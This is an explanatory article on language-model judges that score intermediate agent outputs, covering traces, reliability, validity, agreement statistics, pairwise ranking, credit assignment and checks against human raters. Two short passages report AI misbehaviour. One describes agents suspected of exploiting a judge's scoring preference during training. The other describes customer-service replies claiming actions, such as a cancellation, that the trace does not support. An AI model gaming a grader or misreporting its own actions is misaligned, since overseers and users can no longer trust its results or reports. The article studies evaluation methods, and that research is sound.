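# Language models as graders of intermediate agent outputs, and how their scores are validated

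## What is scored, and what a score can mean

A multi-agent system is software in which several agents, each with its own job, work on one task. An agent is now usually a language model to which a developer has given a role, a prompt and sometimes tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agents may work one after another, answer to a leader, debate, or talk in a group; *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists all four as common arrangements. Anthropic's Research feature is a commercial example. According to the company's description, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, one agent plans the research and then creates others that search in parallel and condense their findings before returning them.

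Most of the text that a multi-agent system produces never reaches the user. To find out which parts are good, developers often ask another language model, the judge, to score them. A preference score is the judge's rating of how good or useful an output is. Developers can use these scores to decide which agent to improve, which to run on a cheaper model and which to drop. This is wise only if the scores reflect what matters to the final result, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

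### The trace and the missing answer key

A judge works from the trace, the full record of one run: every message, tool call and result, in order. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a guide for developers, recommends scoring whole traces because they reveal more than the final answer about why an agent succeeds or fails. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace, which is only a record, from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the limitation of judging from a record by representing an ordinary judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item, $C$ is the context the developer supplies, such as a rubric, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. If the decisive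 fact is in neither $x$ nor $C$, the verdict can only be a guess.

Final answers are often easy to check. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, asked a two-agent system how many points the Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored at a particular race, which the system first had to identify from a remark by Kimi Räikkönen. The answer is 46, and a one-line program can compare 46 with whatever the system returns. (Not every task is so kind. Experts can disagree about whether a research report is complete.)

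The steps leading to 46 can't be checked the same way, because the system can reach the answer by many routes and there is no list of correct intermediate messages to compare with, for example, the planner's third instruction. Gritta and colleagues had to write yes-or-no questions by hand as a substitute, twelve for this task (such as whether the agent looked up the season's race calendar) and 133 for a set of twenty tasks. One run on the Formula 1 question accumulated more than 400,000 tokens (word fragments) of context. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, considers human grading of every intermediate step impractical at scale, which seems right.

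### Four readings of one number

In an invented example, a system of four agents answers factual questions and gets 70% of them right. The planner breaks a question into steps, the searcher looks things up, the solver writes an answer, and the critic reviews it. The solver may then revise the answer. A judge reads the traces of many runs and scores each agent's outputs out of 10. The mean scores are 8 for the planner, 6 for the searcher, 9 for the solver and 7 for the critic.

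The tempting conclusion is that the solver is the strongest part of the system and the searcher the weakest, so that the searcher is the one to cut. But the searcher's 6 could express at least four things:

- the quality of the text, meaning how clear, complete and well organised it is;
- its correctness, for instance whether a fact is true or whether an error flagged by the critic is a real error;
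- its contribution, or functional importance: how much the system's result changes when someone removes or alters the agent in a stated way;
- reliance, meaning how often the rest of the system actually uses what the agent produces.

Suppose the question is what year a certain bridge opened. The searcher returns one line from a council website that gives the year without explanation. The line is poor prose, but the solver would otherwise guess, so its answer depends on that line. The critic then writes three clear paragraphs on the difference between a ceremonial opening and the first day of traffic. Everything in them is true, but the solver reads them and doesn't change its answer. The planner's plan was to find the bridge and then find the date. The solver relied on this plan completely, but the plan contributed almost nothing because the solver would have taken the same steps without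 it.

Real systems show the same gaps. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. One is a pipeline with a planner, an executor (the agent that writes the answer) and a reviewer. The other is a group of three peers who discuss one shared answer and must all approve it. When the pipeline's reviewer warned of an error, the error was real 86.1% of the time, against 64.4% for the peers, so a judge grading critiques for correctness should score the pipeline's reviewer higher. Yet after a useful critique, the pipeline changed its next answer only 33.6% of the time, while the peer group did so 93.5% of the time. The peers also solved more problems, 89.2% against 85.2%. The two designs differ in several ways, so the experiment does not prove that ignored critique caused the pipeline's lower accuracy. It does show that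 a system can fail to act on most useful critiques even when its reviewer's warnings are usually correct.

Two further results from the same experiments make reliance harder to interpret. When the reviewer wrongly flagged a correct answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and the peer group only 71%, so heavier reliance on critique also meant accepting more bad critique. When Yang and colleagues required the executor to acknowledge each critique in words, useful critique changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, down from 33.6%. A judge that reads these acknowledgements in the trace may well overestimate the reviewer's influence.

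A system can also follow good procedure without reaching a correct result, or the reverse. On the Formula 1 question, Gritta and colleagues scored three versions of their system, each built on a different OpenAI model, for how faithfully they followed a recommended procedure. The version with the highest score, 97 out of 100, picked the wrong drivers and failed. A version that scored 84 answered correctly, although it added up the points without the code tool that the checklist required. One task can't show how often this happens, but across five newly written tasks, the same two versions had almost identical mean procedure scores (79.6 and 79.8) and answered three and four questions correctly, respectively.

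An agent that contributes little content can also matter a great deal. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, planted false statements in the outputs of one agent at a time and measured how far the system's score dropped. Some of these low-content agents could still make the whole system fail because of their position in the workflow. The same paper points out that a final score has no true division into shares for each agent. The invented system's 70%, for example, doesn't determine how much credit belongs to the searcher. Even successful runs may contain redundant or irrelevant messages, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes, so success doesn't show that every message helped.

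One remedy is to ask the judge about each meaning separately. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) asks a model reviewing a customer-service agent first whether a step matters for the success of the task, and then whether the step was a mistake. This is better than a single grade, but the reviewer's answer about whether the step matters is still an opinion based on reading, since nobody has rerun the task without the step. The model may also confuse the criteria even when the prompt separates them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that judges often confuse fluency and relevance, which are much easier to tell apart than correctness and contribution.

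### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether repeated scoring, or scoring by another judge, gives the same scores, and validity is whether the scores measure what people say they measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity. Averaging over many runs shrinks random error, so the 8, 6, 9 and 7 in the example could be very stable. But it doesn't correct the systematic error of a judge that consistently rewards good prose when the developer wanted to measure contribution.

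Psychologists often express reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things scored. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) explains that at 0.7, a common threshold, 70% of the variation is real and 30% is measurement error. Reliability depends on the outputs being scored as well as on the judge. If the real differences between outputs have a variance of 4 and the judge's errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judge scores outputs that are nearly all alike, with a real variance of 0.25, reliability drops to 0.2, even though the judge is no worse. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a related warning about a coefficient that measures whether scores on a rubric's items rise and fall together. In its example, the coefficient is 0.52,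 and it would still be 0.52 if the scorer made no errors.

A judge's scores can be highly reliable without being valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. The worse of the two chose the answer in that position in roughly 69% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

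Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the correct verdict, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed it on only 31.9% of those that should have.

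The study concerns scientific claims, but the same test applies to agents. An evaluator can replace the searcher's line about the bridge with an equally tidy line that lacks the year. If the score barely changes, it was not measuring contribution.

A score is valid or invalid only under a particular interpretation. The 7 given to the critic may be a valid measure of how well it writes, and agreement between the judge and human raters supports that interpretation. The same agreement supports a claim about how much the critic contributed only if the raters could see the contribution themselves.

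### The statistics

Researchers use a few standard statistics to compare model judges with people, or scores with results. Simple examples with invented numbers are enough to show how each one works.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and a person each sort 100 of the critic's messages into useful and useless. Each calls 80 of them useful, and they agree on 84. Labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree on 68 messages on average (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2, times 100), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The correction can be large. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answer pairs with human verdicts, Norman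 and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a person also rates the four agents and gives the planner 6, the searcher 5, the solver 10 and the critic 7. The correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores of 8, 6, 9 and 7 is 0.84.

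Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks and ignores the distances between scores. The judge and the person agree on first and last place but rank the planner and the critic in opposite order, so the Spearman correlation is 0.8.

Kendall's tau also uses only the order, but it compares the agents in pairs. Four agents make six pairs. The two raters order five pairs the same way and one the opposite way, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A judge that ranked the agents at random would get a tau at least that high one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orderings give one.

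R-squared measures how much better a set of predictions does than always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared prediction errors}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average}}$$

If the judge's scores serve directly as predictions of the person's ratings, the squared errors add up to 6 and the squared differences between the ratings and their average add up to 14, so R-squared is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. If a stricter person gave every agent three points fewer, the order would be the same and the Pearson correlation would still be 0.84, but the squared errors would add up to 54 and R-squared would be 1 − 54/14, or about −2.9. Despite its name, R-squared is negative whenever the predictions do worse than predicting the average rating for every agent. This tends to happen when someone fits a formula to one group of systems and tries it on another.

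AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose the judge gives the solver 9, 8 and 6 in three runs that ended in a correct answer, and 7 and 5 in two runs that ended in a wrong one. The correct run scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a correct run with a wrong one, so the AUC is 0.83. Uninformative scores would give 0.5.

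## How a judge is asked to score an agent's output

The simplest judge prompts fit on half a page. One in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test set for judges of agents, contains the user's instruction and the full trace. The model has to look for errors, explain its reasoning, and finish with TRUE if the agent completed the task or FALSE if it didn't. A developer who wants a score for the searcher or the critic has to change almost all of this, and the score's meaning depends on what the judge reads, the question it answers, the form of its reply, and the way its replies are combined into one number.

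### What the judge sees

A judge can read an agent's output alone, the output with everything that came before it, or the whole trace. The developer may also give the judge the final result, the documents the agent worked from, or a reference answer.

A judge often needs to see more than the agent's output. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-service desk and inserted single errors into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of error left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these errors, depending on the kind, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these errors and none of 100 correct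 runs.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it was shown. When the model read every step but was asked to judge the reply, it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool.

Giving a judge the source documents can matter more than which judge is used. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge checked this cautious reply three times without the passages and flagged no errors. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range in the first one. On a larger set of labelled claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive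 judge, which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, did not make up for the missing source.

Giving the judge more material does not always help. The most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, while hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered its performance by 2 to 5 percentage points. A long trace can easily bury the relevant material in the same way. Kumar and colleagues found that reference answers helped on questions with a single right answer but hurt on news summaries. There, adding a correct reference summary to the article wiped out 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought, presumably because the judge took legitimate differences for errors. Most intermediate outputs are more like the summaries. For example, there are many acceptable plans for finding a bridge's opening date.

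The hardest choice is whether to include what happened afterwards. Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, argue against it. A model writes each step without knowing what will follow, and a judge who has seen the ending may find an early step more coherent than it was, or miss an early flaw. Their method, CaSE (causal stepwise evaluation), therefore scores step $k$ using only the question $Q$ and the preceding steps:

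$$\text{score}_k = J(\text{step}_k \mid Q, \text{step}_1, \dots, \text{step}_{k-1})$$

The test of CaSE used 100 model-written solutions from each of two sets of mathematics problems. Three specialists in mathematics education labelled every step for relevance (whether it addresses a necessary part of the question) and coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps). Labels for correctness already existed. Seven models then judged the steps, both with CaSE and with the whole solution in view.

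On the grade-school problems, the models' average accuracy in judging correctness rose from 0.71 when they saw the whole solution to 0.91 with CaSE. Most of the gain came from the weaker models; GPT-4o only went from 0.903 to 0.927. For relevance and coherence, the average gains were less than 0.01, which fits poorly with the hindsight argument, since that argument was mainly about relevance and coherence. Some of the benefit may come from giving a weak model less to read at once.

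CaSE is suited to judging whether a step was sensible when the agent took it, but not whether the step mattered. In the bridge example, a judge shown nothing after the critic's three paragraphs can't take into account that the solver ignores them. Judging a step's contribution requires including the later steps, which risks outcome leakage, where seeing whether the final answer was right biases the scores for earlier steps.

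Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, apply the same restriction to agents that use tools. Their judge sees what the agent had at that step, including its list of tools, but not later steps or its own earlier verdicts. Leaving out earlier verdicts is a sensible precaution. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that data from a previous evaluation can shift a judge's scores, and that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the shift in the case it tested. In a multi-agent system, however, the trace itself often includes one agent's opinion of another.

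### Ratings and rubrics

The most direct method is to ask the judge for a number. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) give the judge an agent's role, input, action and any tool results, and ask for a score from 0 to 10. They found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, perhaps because ratings like "7 out of 10" are much more common in models' training data than ratings like 0.305. The tool results help the judge identify which agent caused a failure. If one agent crashes because a file is missing, the judge is supposed to give the low score to the agent that should have saved the file.

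The wording of a scale can build in the assumption that agents are opponents. *CoMAS* (2025) uses one score from 1 to 3 to reward both an agent that solves a problem and an agent that evaluates the solution. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the evaluation is unhelpful or wrong, while a 1 means that the evaluation has found fatal mistakes. The score is then rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the solver gains what the evaluator loses. An evaluator that rightly approves a correct solution can't do well on this scale, although approving correct work is part of its job.

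Rubrics have separate scores for qualities such as relevance, coherence and correctness. The developer can report these scores separately or combine them, but combining them discards information. A critic rated 9 for clarity and 3 for usefulness has the same average as one rated 6 for both, even though the second is more useful.

Combining the scores of individual steps raises a similar problem. Do and colleagues count a whole solution as coherent only if every step is coherent. If nine steps out of ten pass, that rule gives a score of 0, whereas the average is 0.9. The strict rule makes more sense when one bad step ruins everything after it, while averaging makes more sense when later agents can repair mistakes.

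### Pairwise comparison

Instead of giving a number, a judge can read two outputs and choose the better one. The standard way to turn many such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Suppose a developer has two versions of the critic, and the judge prefers version A in 15 of 20 comparisons. The strengths that make this record most likely are those for which the predicted probability equals the observed 0.75. Solving the formula for the difference gives

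$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

This number is the log-odds that A wins. Only differences between scores matter, so the developer can set $s_B$ to 0 and $s_A$ to 1.10. If B beats a third version, C, by the same margin, the model predicts log-odds of 2.20 that A beats C, or a 90% chance, even if the judge has never compared them.

A score based on only 20 comparisons is uncertain. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new sets of comparisons from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each. For 15 wins in 20, about 96% of the new sets contain between 11 and 18 wins, so the log-odds could plausibly be between 0.20 and 2.20.

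Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the judge's probability for each choice instead of a bare win or loss. Because the order of presentation can sway a judge, they average the probabilities from both orders. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, the corrected value is 0.75. Judges can also contradict themselves by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that can't be reproduced by giving each output a single strength score. Fitting such scores still helped when eight judges ranked summaries, giving an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.49, against 0.45 for averaging each summary's chances of winning.

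All of this assumes that the two items answer the same question. Drafts from two versions of the solver can, but the planner and the critic do different jobs, and it isn't clear what "better" would mean between them. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with rewards for two programming agents. The coder's reward is the share of tests its code passes, and the tester's reward depends on whether a known correct program passes the tests it wrote. If both agents score 0.9, both are doing well, but you can't tell from the scores which one the system needs more.

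Direct ratings score every agent out of 10, which hides the fact that scores for different roles may not be comparable. Li and colleagues tested three data-science agents, whose mean scores before training were 5.43 for preparing the data, 4.55 for building the predictive model and 5.56 for producing the predictions. The 4.55 could mean that the second agent was weak, that its job was harder, or that the judge scored that role more strictly.

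Even two outputs from the same role may not be comparable. As Li and colleagues point out, each agent's input depends on what earlier agents wrote, so two runs that start from the same question soon diverge. A critic that receives a terrible draft has more problems to find than one given a good draft. A fairer comparison would pause the run just before the critic's turn and give both versions of the critic the same draft.

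A developer can score agents in different roles on the same question by asking which contributed more. The agents may judge this by rating one another, as in the DyLAN system, or a model may judge it by estimating what would have happened without each agent (simulated removal).

### Credit from several runs

*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) presents a method for improving the prompts of all the agents in a system at once. This is difficult because a developer can usually measure only whether the whole system succeeded, not how each agent's prompt contributed. The method has a judge make comparisons, but not between different agents, such as the planner and the critic.

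The method starts with several candidate prompts for each agent. It combines them into complete systems, taking one candidate for each agent, and runs every system on the same query. The judge then receives a small group of these runs, three by default. For each run it sees the final output of every agent and the score of the whole system, and it gives each agent a credit from −1 (harmful) to +1 (helpful), with 0 for a neutral or unclear effect. If $c_{q,a,i}$ is the credit that agent $a$ receives on query $q$ when it uses prompt $i$, the prompt's score is the average over the set of queries $Q$:

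$$r_{a,i} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} c_{q,a,i}$$

A separate optimizer keeps the better prompts for each agent, writes variations, and the cycle begins again.

The judge's prompt includes an example in which a planner, a formatter and a critic must find the number that gives 11 when doubled and then increased by 3. In the first run, they answer 4 and each receives +1. In the second, the planner guesses 5, the formatter presents this neatly and the critic approves it. The planner gets −1, the critic −0.8 and the formatter +1. In the third, the planner solves the equation but the formatter writes "x = 4", which breaks the output rules. The formatter gets −1, and the critic, which approved the answer, still gets +0.9.

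The formatter's +1 in the second run makes sense as a grade for doing its own job well, but not as a measure of contribution, since neatly presenting a wrong answer did nothing for the result. Under the prompt, the judge may also give unequal credits to runs with equal scores, based on reasoning and on how well agents kept to their roles. When all the runs in a group succeed or all fail, the credits come close to ordinary preference scores. Because the credits need not add up to the system's score, a credit of −0.8 doesn't measure how much the critic lowered accuracy.

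Zehle tested the method on programming tasks, arithmetic word problems and questions that require facts from several documents, with three or four agents in each system. The two rival methods, GEPA and MIPROv2, also rewrite prompts automatically, and all had a nominal budget of 10 million tokens. The results are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three repetitions:

| Prompts | Programming | Arithmetic | Multi-document questions |
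|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5.5 | 59.2 | 9.7 |
| GEPA | 23.0 | 61.3 | 10.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 18.4 | 69.8 | 14.2 |
| CANTANTE | 41.9 | 82.3 | 11.9 |

The gains on the first two are large. On the third, the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between repetitions.

Zehle also tested whether the individual credits were responsible for CANTANTE's accuracy on arithmetic. In a single repetition, CANTANTE reached 84.0%. When every agent instead received the whole system's score, accuracy fell to 70.6% with the same number of optimization steps. This simpler method doesn't need a judge, though, and it reached 79.6% when the budget saved on judging went to extra steps. The gap of 4.4 points is about as large as the usual variation between repetitions, so it's weak evidence that the judge is a better use of the budget than extra steps.

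Accuracy dropped to 29.6% with two runs in each group instead of three, and was 84.8% with five. Zehle suggests that two runs don't contain enough overlapping variation to separate the agents' effects, so individual credits become too noisy. This seems plausible because the prompts of all agents change together. If run A has a better planner and a better critic than run B, the judge can't tell from the outcome alone which change helped.

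The arithmetic system also had three agents that did the same job in parallel before a fourth agent combined their answers. The first agent's credits barely correlated with the system's score, the second's did correlate, and the third's correlated more strongly. Zehle attributes this to the fourth agent reading the answers in a fixed order and giving more attention to later ones. If so, the credits reflect a real difference in how much the fourth agent relied on each answer. But the judge may also favour later answers, and it saw the system's score before giving credit, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

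### Averaging over repeats and judges

A judge may give the same output a 6 today and an 8 tomorrow. If these errors are independent, averaging four scores halves their typical size. In practice, the errors of language models tend to coincide, and averaging then helps much less. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

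independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten judges, but this still reduces them to about 3.5. Changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

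Asking one judge repeatedly is usually worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models, so the extra votes add almost nothing. In the customer-service experiment, Mohammadi took the majority of three votes, which roughly tripled the running time without a measurable gain. Some replies ended with an invented promise, such as a claim, unsupported by the trace, to have cancelled a subscription. The majority vote missed 42 of 50 such errors, including 32 that all three votes missed.

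Qian and colleagues weight judges differently by adding a parameter $\sigma_k$ for each judge $k$ to the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that the judge prefers output $i$ to output $j$ then depends on $(s_i - s_j)/\sigma_k$. A judge whose choices fit a consistent ranking gets a small $\sigma_k$ and more influence, and the method needs no human labels. On the summaries, this raised the correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. But if most judges consistently prefer longer answers, the combined ranking will also place longer answers higher.

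Nor can any amount of averaging supply a document that none of the judges saw.

### What the scores are used for

Choosing between several outputs for the same input is the least demanding use of a judge, because the judge only has to rank them correctly. If all its scores are two points too high, the ranking stays the same.

Developers also use judges to select training data. From a pool of 159,000 solutions, Do and colleagues used CaSE to pick 1,000 in which every step was relevant and coherent. A model with 32 billion parameters answered 36.7% of test problems correctly after training on them. When trained instead on 1,000 solutions that other researchers had selected from the same pool for difficulty, diversity and quality, it answered 30.0% correctly.

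A badly informed judge can make a system's output worse if the system acts on its criticism. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers after feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements was nearly as harmful as feedback from the judge that had not seen the task.

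Flaws in a judge's scores matter more when the scores are used as training rewards, because the agents learn whatever the judge favours. Li and colleagues trained a three-agent mathematics system this way and raised its accuracy on competition problems from 49.2% to 66.7% at the best point in training. Their data-science system's success rate rose from 43.8% to 56.2% on tasks that involve predicting a category, then fell back to 43.8%. On tasks that involve predicting a quantity, it rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there. The judge had been scoring every agent between 0.5 and 1.8 points higher on the quantity tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference, although with only six test tasks and one training run it could be a coincidence.

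Deciding whether to drop an agent is the most demanding use of a score. The developer has to compare agents in different roles and predict how the system would behave without one of them, using only runs that included that agent.

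## Checking judges against human ratings

Developers most often check a judge by asking people to score a sample of the same outputs with the same rubric. They then measure how closely the two sets of scores agree, usually with kappa or a correlation. In the invented four-agent system, for example, three people could label 100 of the critic's messages as useful or useless, and the developer could compare their labels with the judge's.

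Several people should label each message, because the judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. A kappa of 0.6 between the judge and a person is good if two people reach 0.65, but poor if they reach 0.95. Even with both figures, there is no accepted rule for how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer.

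### The alternative annotator test

To test whether the judge could replace one of the human raters, the developer leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge's ratings match those of the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater's do.

Suppose the developer leaves out the first of the three raters. For each message, the judge's score is the share of the other two raters who chose the same label as the judge, and the first rater is scored the same way. (For numerical ratings, the score depends instead on the distance between ratings.) The developer then counts the messages on which the judge scored higher and those on which the first rater did, adding ties to both counts.

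Suppose the judge and the first rater chose the same label for 80 of the 100 messages. On the other 20, the remaining two raters both sided with the judge 6 times, both sided with the first rater 10 times, and split 4 times. Matching labels and splits both count as ties, so there are 84 ties. The judge therefore did at least as well as the first rater on 90 messages, giving $\rho_{\text{judge}} = 0.90$, and the first rater did at least as well as the judge on 94, giving $\rho_{\text{person}} = 0.94$.

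The person did slightly better, but the judge is much cheaper, so the test lets the judge be worse by a margin $\varepsilon$. The judge beats the person if the data give good evidence that

$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The evidence comes from a t-test:

$$t = \frac{(\rho_{\text{person}} - \rho_{\text{judge}}) - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of messages and $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-message difference, which is 0.4 in the example. With the same labels, the judge wins at a margin of 0.2, where $t$ is −4, but not at a margin of 0.1, where $t$ is −1.5, because the usual 5% threshold requires $t$ to be below about −1.66.

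The developer repeats this for the other two raters and applies a correction for running several related tests at once. The winning rate, $\omega$, is the share of raters the judge beats. The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5, so with three raters it must beat at least two.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their trials of models from 2024, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A claim that a judge passed is therefore hard to interpret without the margin.

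The test assumes that there is no answer key and that the raters' combined view is the best available approximation to the truth. It also assumes that the raters are competent, since a judge can pass if it is compared with careless ones. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed with one another. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, with at least 30 items per rater for the t-test.

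Comparing a judge with human raters can also mislead when most of the human labels are the same. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. A small model that also gave mostly top scores did at least as well as a person 87% of the time, while the stronger models, which gave fewer top scores, did so about 45% of the time. A weaker judge could look better in the same way if nearly all of an agent's messages are acceptable. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer labels more weight.

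*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to six judges of German law exam answers. With five reviewers and a margin of 0.15, two judges passed the test on human-written answers, each with a winning rate of 0.60. But each reviewer had scored only 7 to 21 answers, and the 95% interval for the main judge's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. When one expert's grades served as the standard instead, the main judge's winning rate was 0.60 on human-written answers and 0 on model-written ones. The samples are too small to establish that the judge does worse on model-written answers, but the possibility matters for scoring agents, whose outputs are all model-written.

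### Agreement on rubrics and known answers

*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 320 test tasks for agents in areas such as finance, law and travel, provides a strong result for intermediate outputs. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores every turn an agent takes on four dimensions: whether it serves the goal, how efficient it is, how well it uses the available information, and whether it checks results. Each task has its own rubric with examples of behaviour. For instance, in a task to reconcile three sales files, reading all three in one call earns a top score for efficiency.

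To check the judge, three experts scored 50 turns, two from each of 25 tasks, after practising together on five others. They used the judge's rubrics and saw the trace up to and including the turn they were scoring. Across the 200 pairs of scores, the judge's Pearson correlation with the experts' average was 0.912. The correlation was highest for serving the goal (0.924) and lowest for checking results (0.886), where the experts had to decide how much checking was enough. Kappa was 0.851 between the judge and the experts and 0.874 among the experts.

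The sample is small, but even if only the 50 turns count as independent, the correlation is probably between about 0.85 and 0.95. It would have been lower against a single expert, because averaging three people's scores removes some of their noise. The rubrics are a bigger concern. Experts wrote them for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 used those as examples to write the rest, which people then reviewed. This means the experts and the judge were mostly applying criteria that the judge's own model had drafted. Their agreement is good evidence that the judge applies the rubrics as people do, but much weaker evidence that the rubrics describe good work.

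Agreement was also high in a study where the raters could see the correct answer. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies circuits, which are groups of components inside a neural network that together perform a task. The agent describes what each component does and what the whole circuit does. The networks were built from known programs, so two judges could compare these descriptions with correct ones, and the lower of their two scores counted.

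Two people did the same for 68 component descriptions. Kappa between the judges and the people was 0.76 for components and 0.80 for whole circuits, compared with 0.83 and 0.96 between the two people.

The agent's intermediate outputs include a validation plan, which describes an experiment to test its hypothesis about a component. Many experiments could test the same hypothesis, so there is no single correct plan to compare with. Khan and colleagues had people score the soundness of the plans from 0 to 2, and left soundness out of the benchmark's headline metrics.

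### Disagreement on preferences

Judges have done much worse when asked which output is better. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated characters who plan, talk and remember events in a small virtual town. At each step, GPT-4o wrote three candidate outputs and ranked them. A person then chose the best candidate or wrote a better one, without having to follow the ranking.

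In one kind of step, a memory gets an importance score, which helps determine whether the character will recall it later. GPT-4o's first choice matched the person's in only 29.3% of these steps, less than the roughly one-third expected from choosing at random. It matched the person's choice in 31.2% of steps for plans, 39.6% for actions, and 51.4% for the questions characters ask themselves when reflecting.

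"Importance" here means a memory's importance to a character, so the 29.3% doesn't directly measure whether judges can tell which steps matter to a result. Only one person labelled each step, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. If the three candidates were often nearly equivalent, two people might not have agreed much more often.

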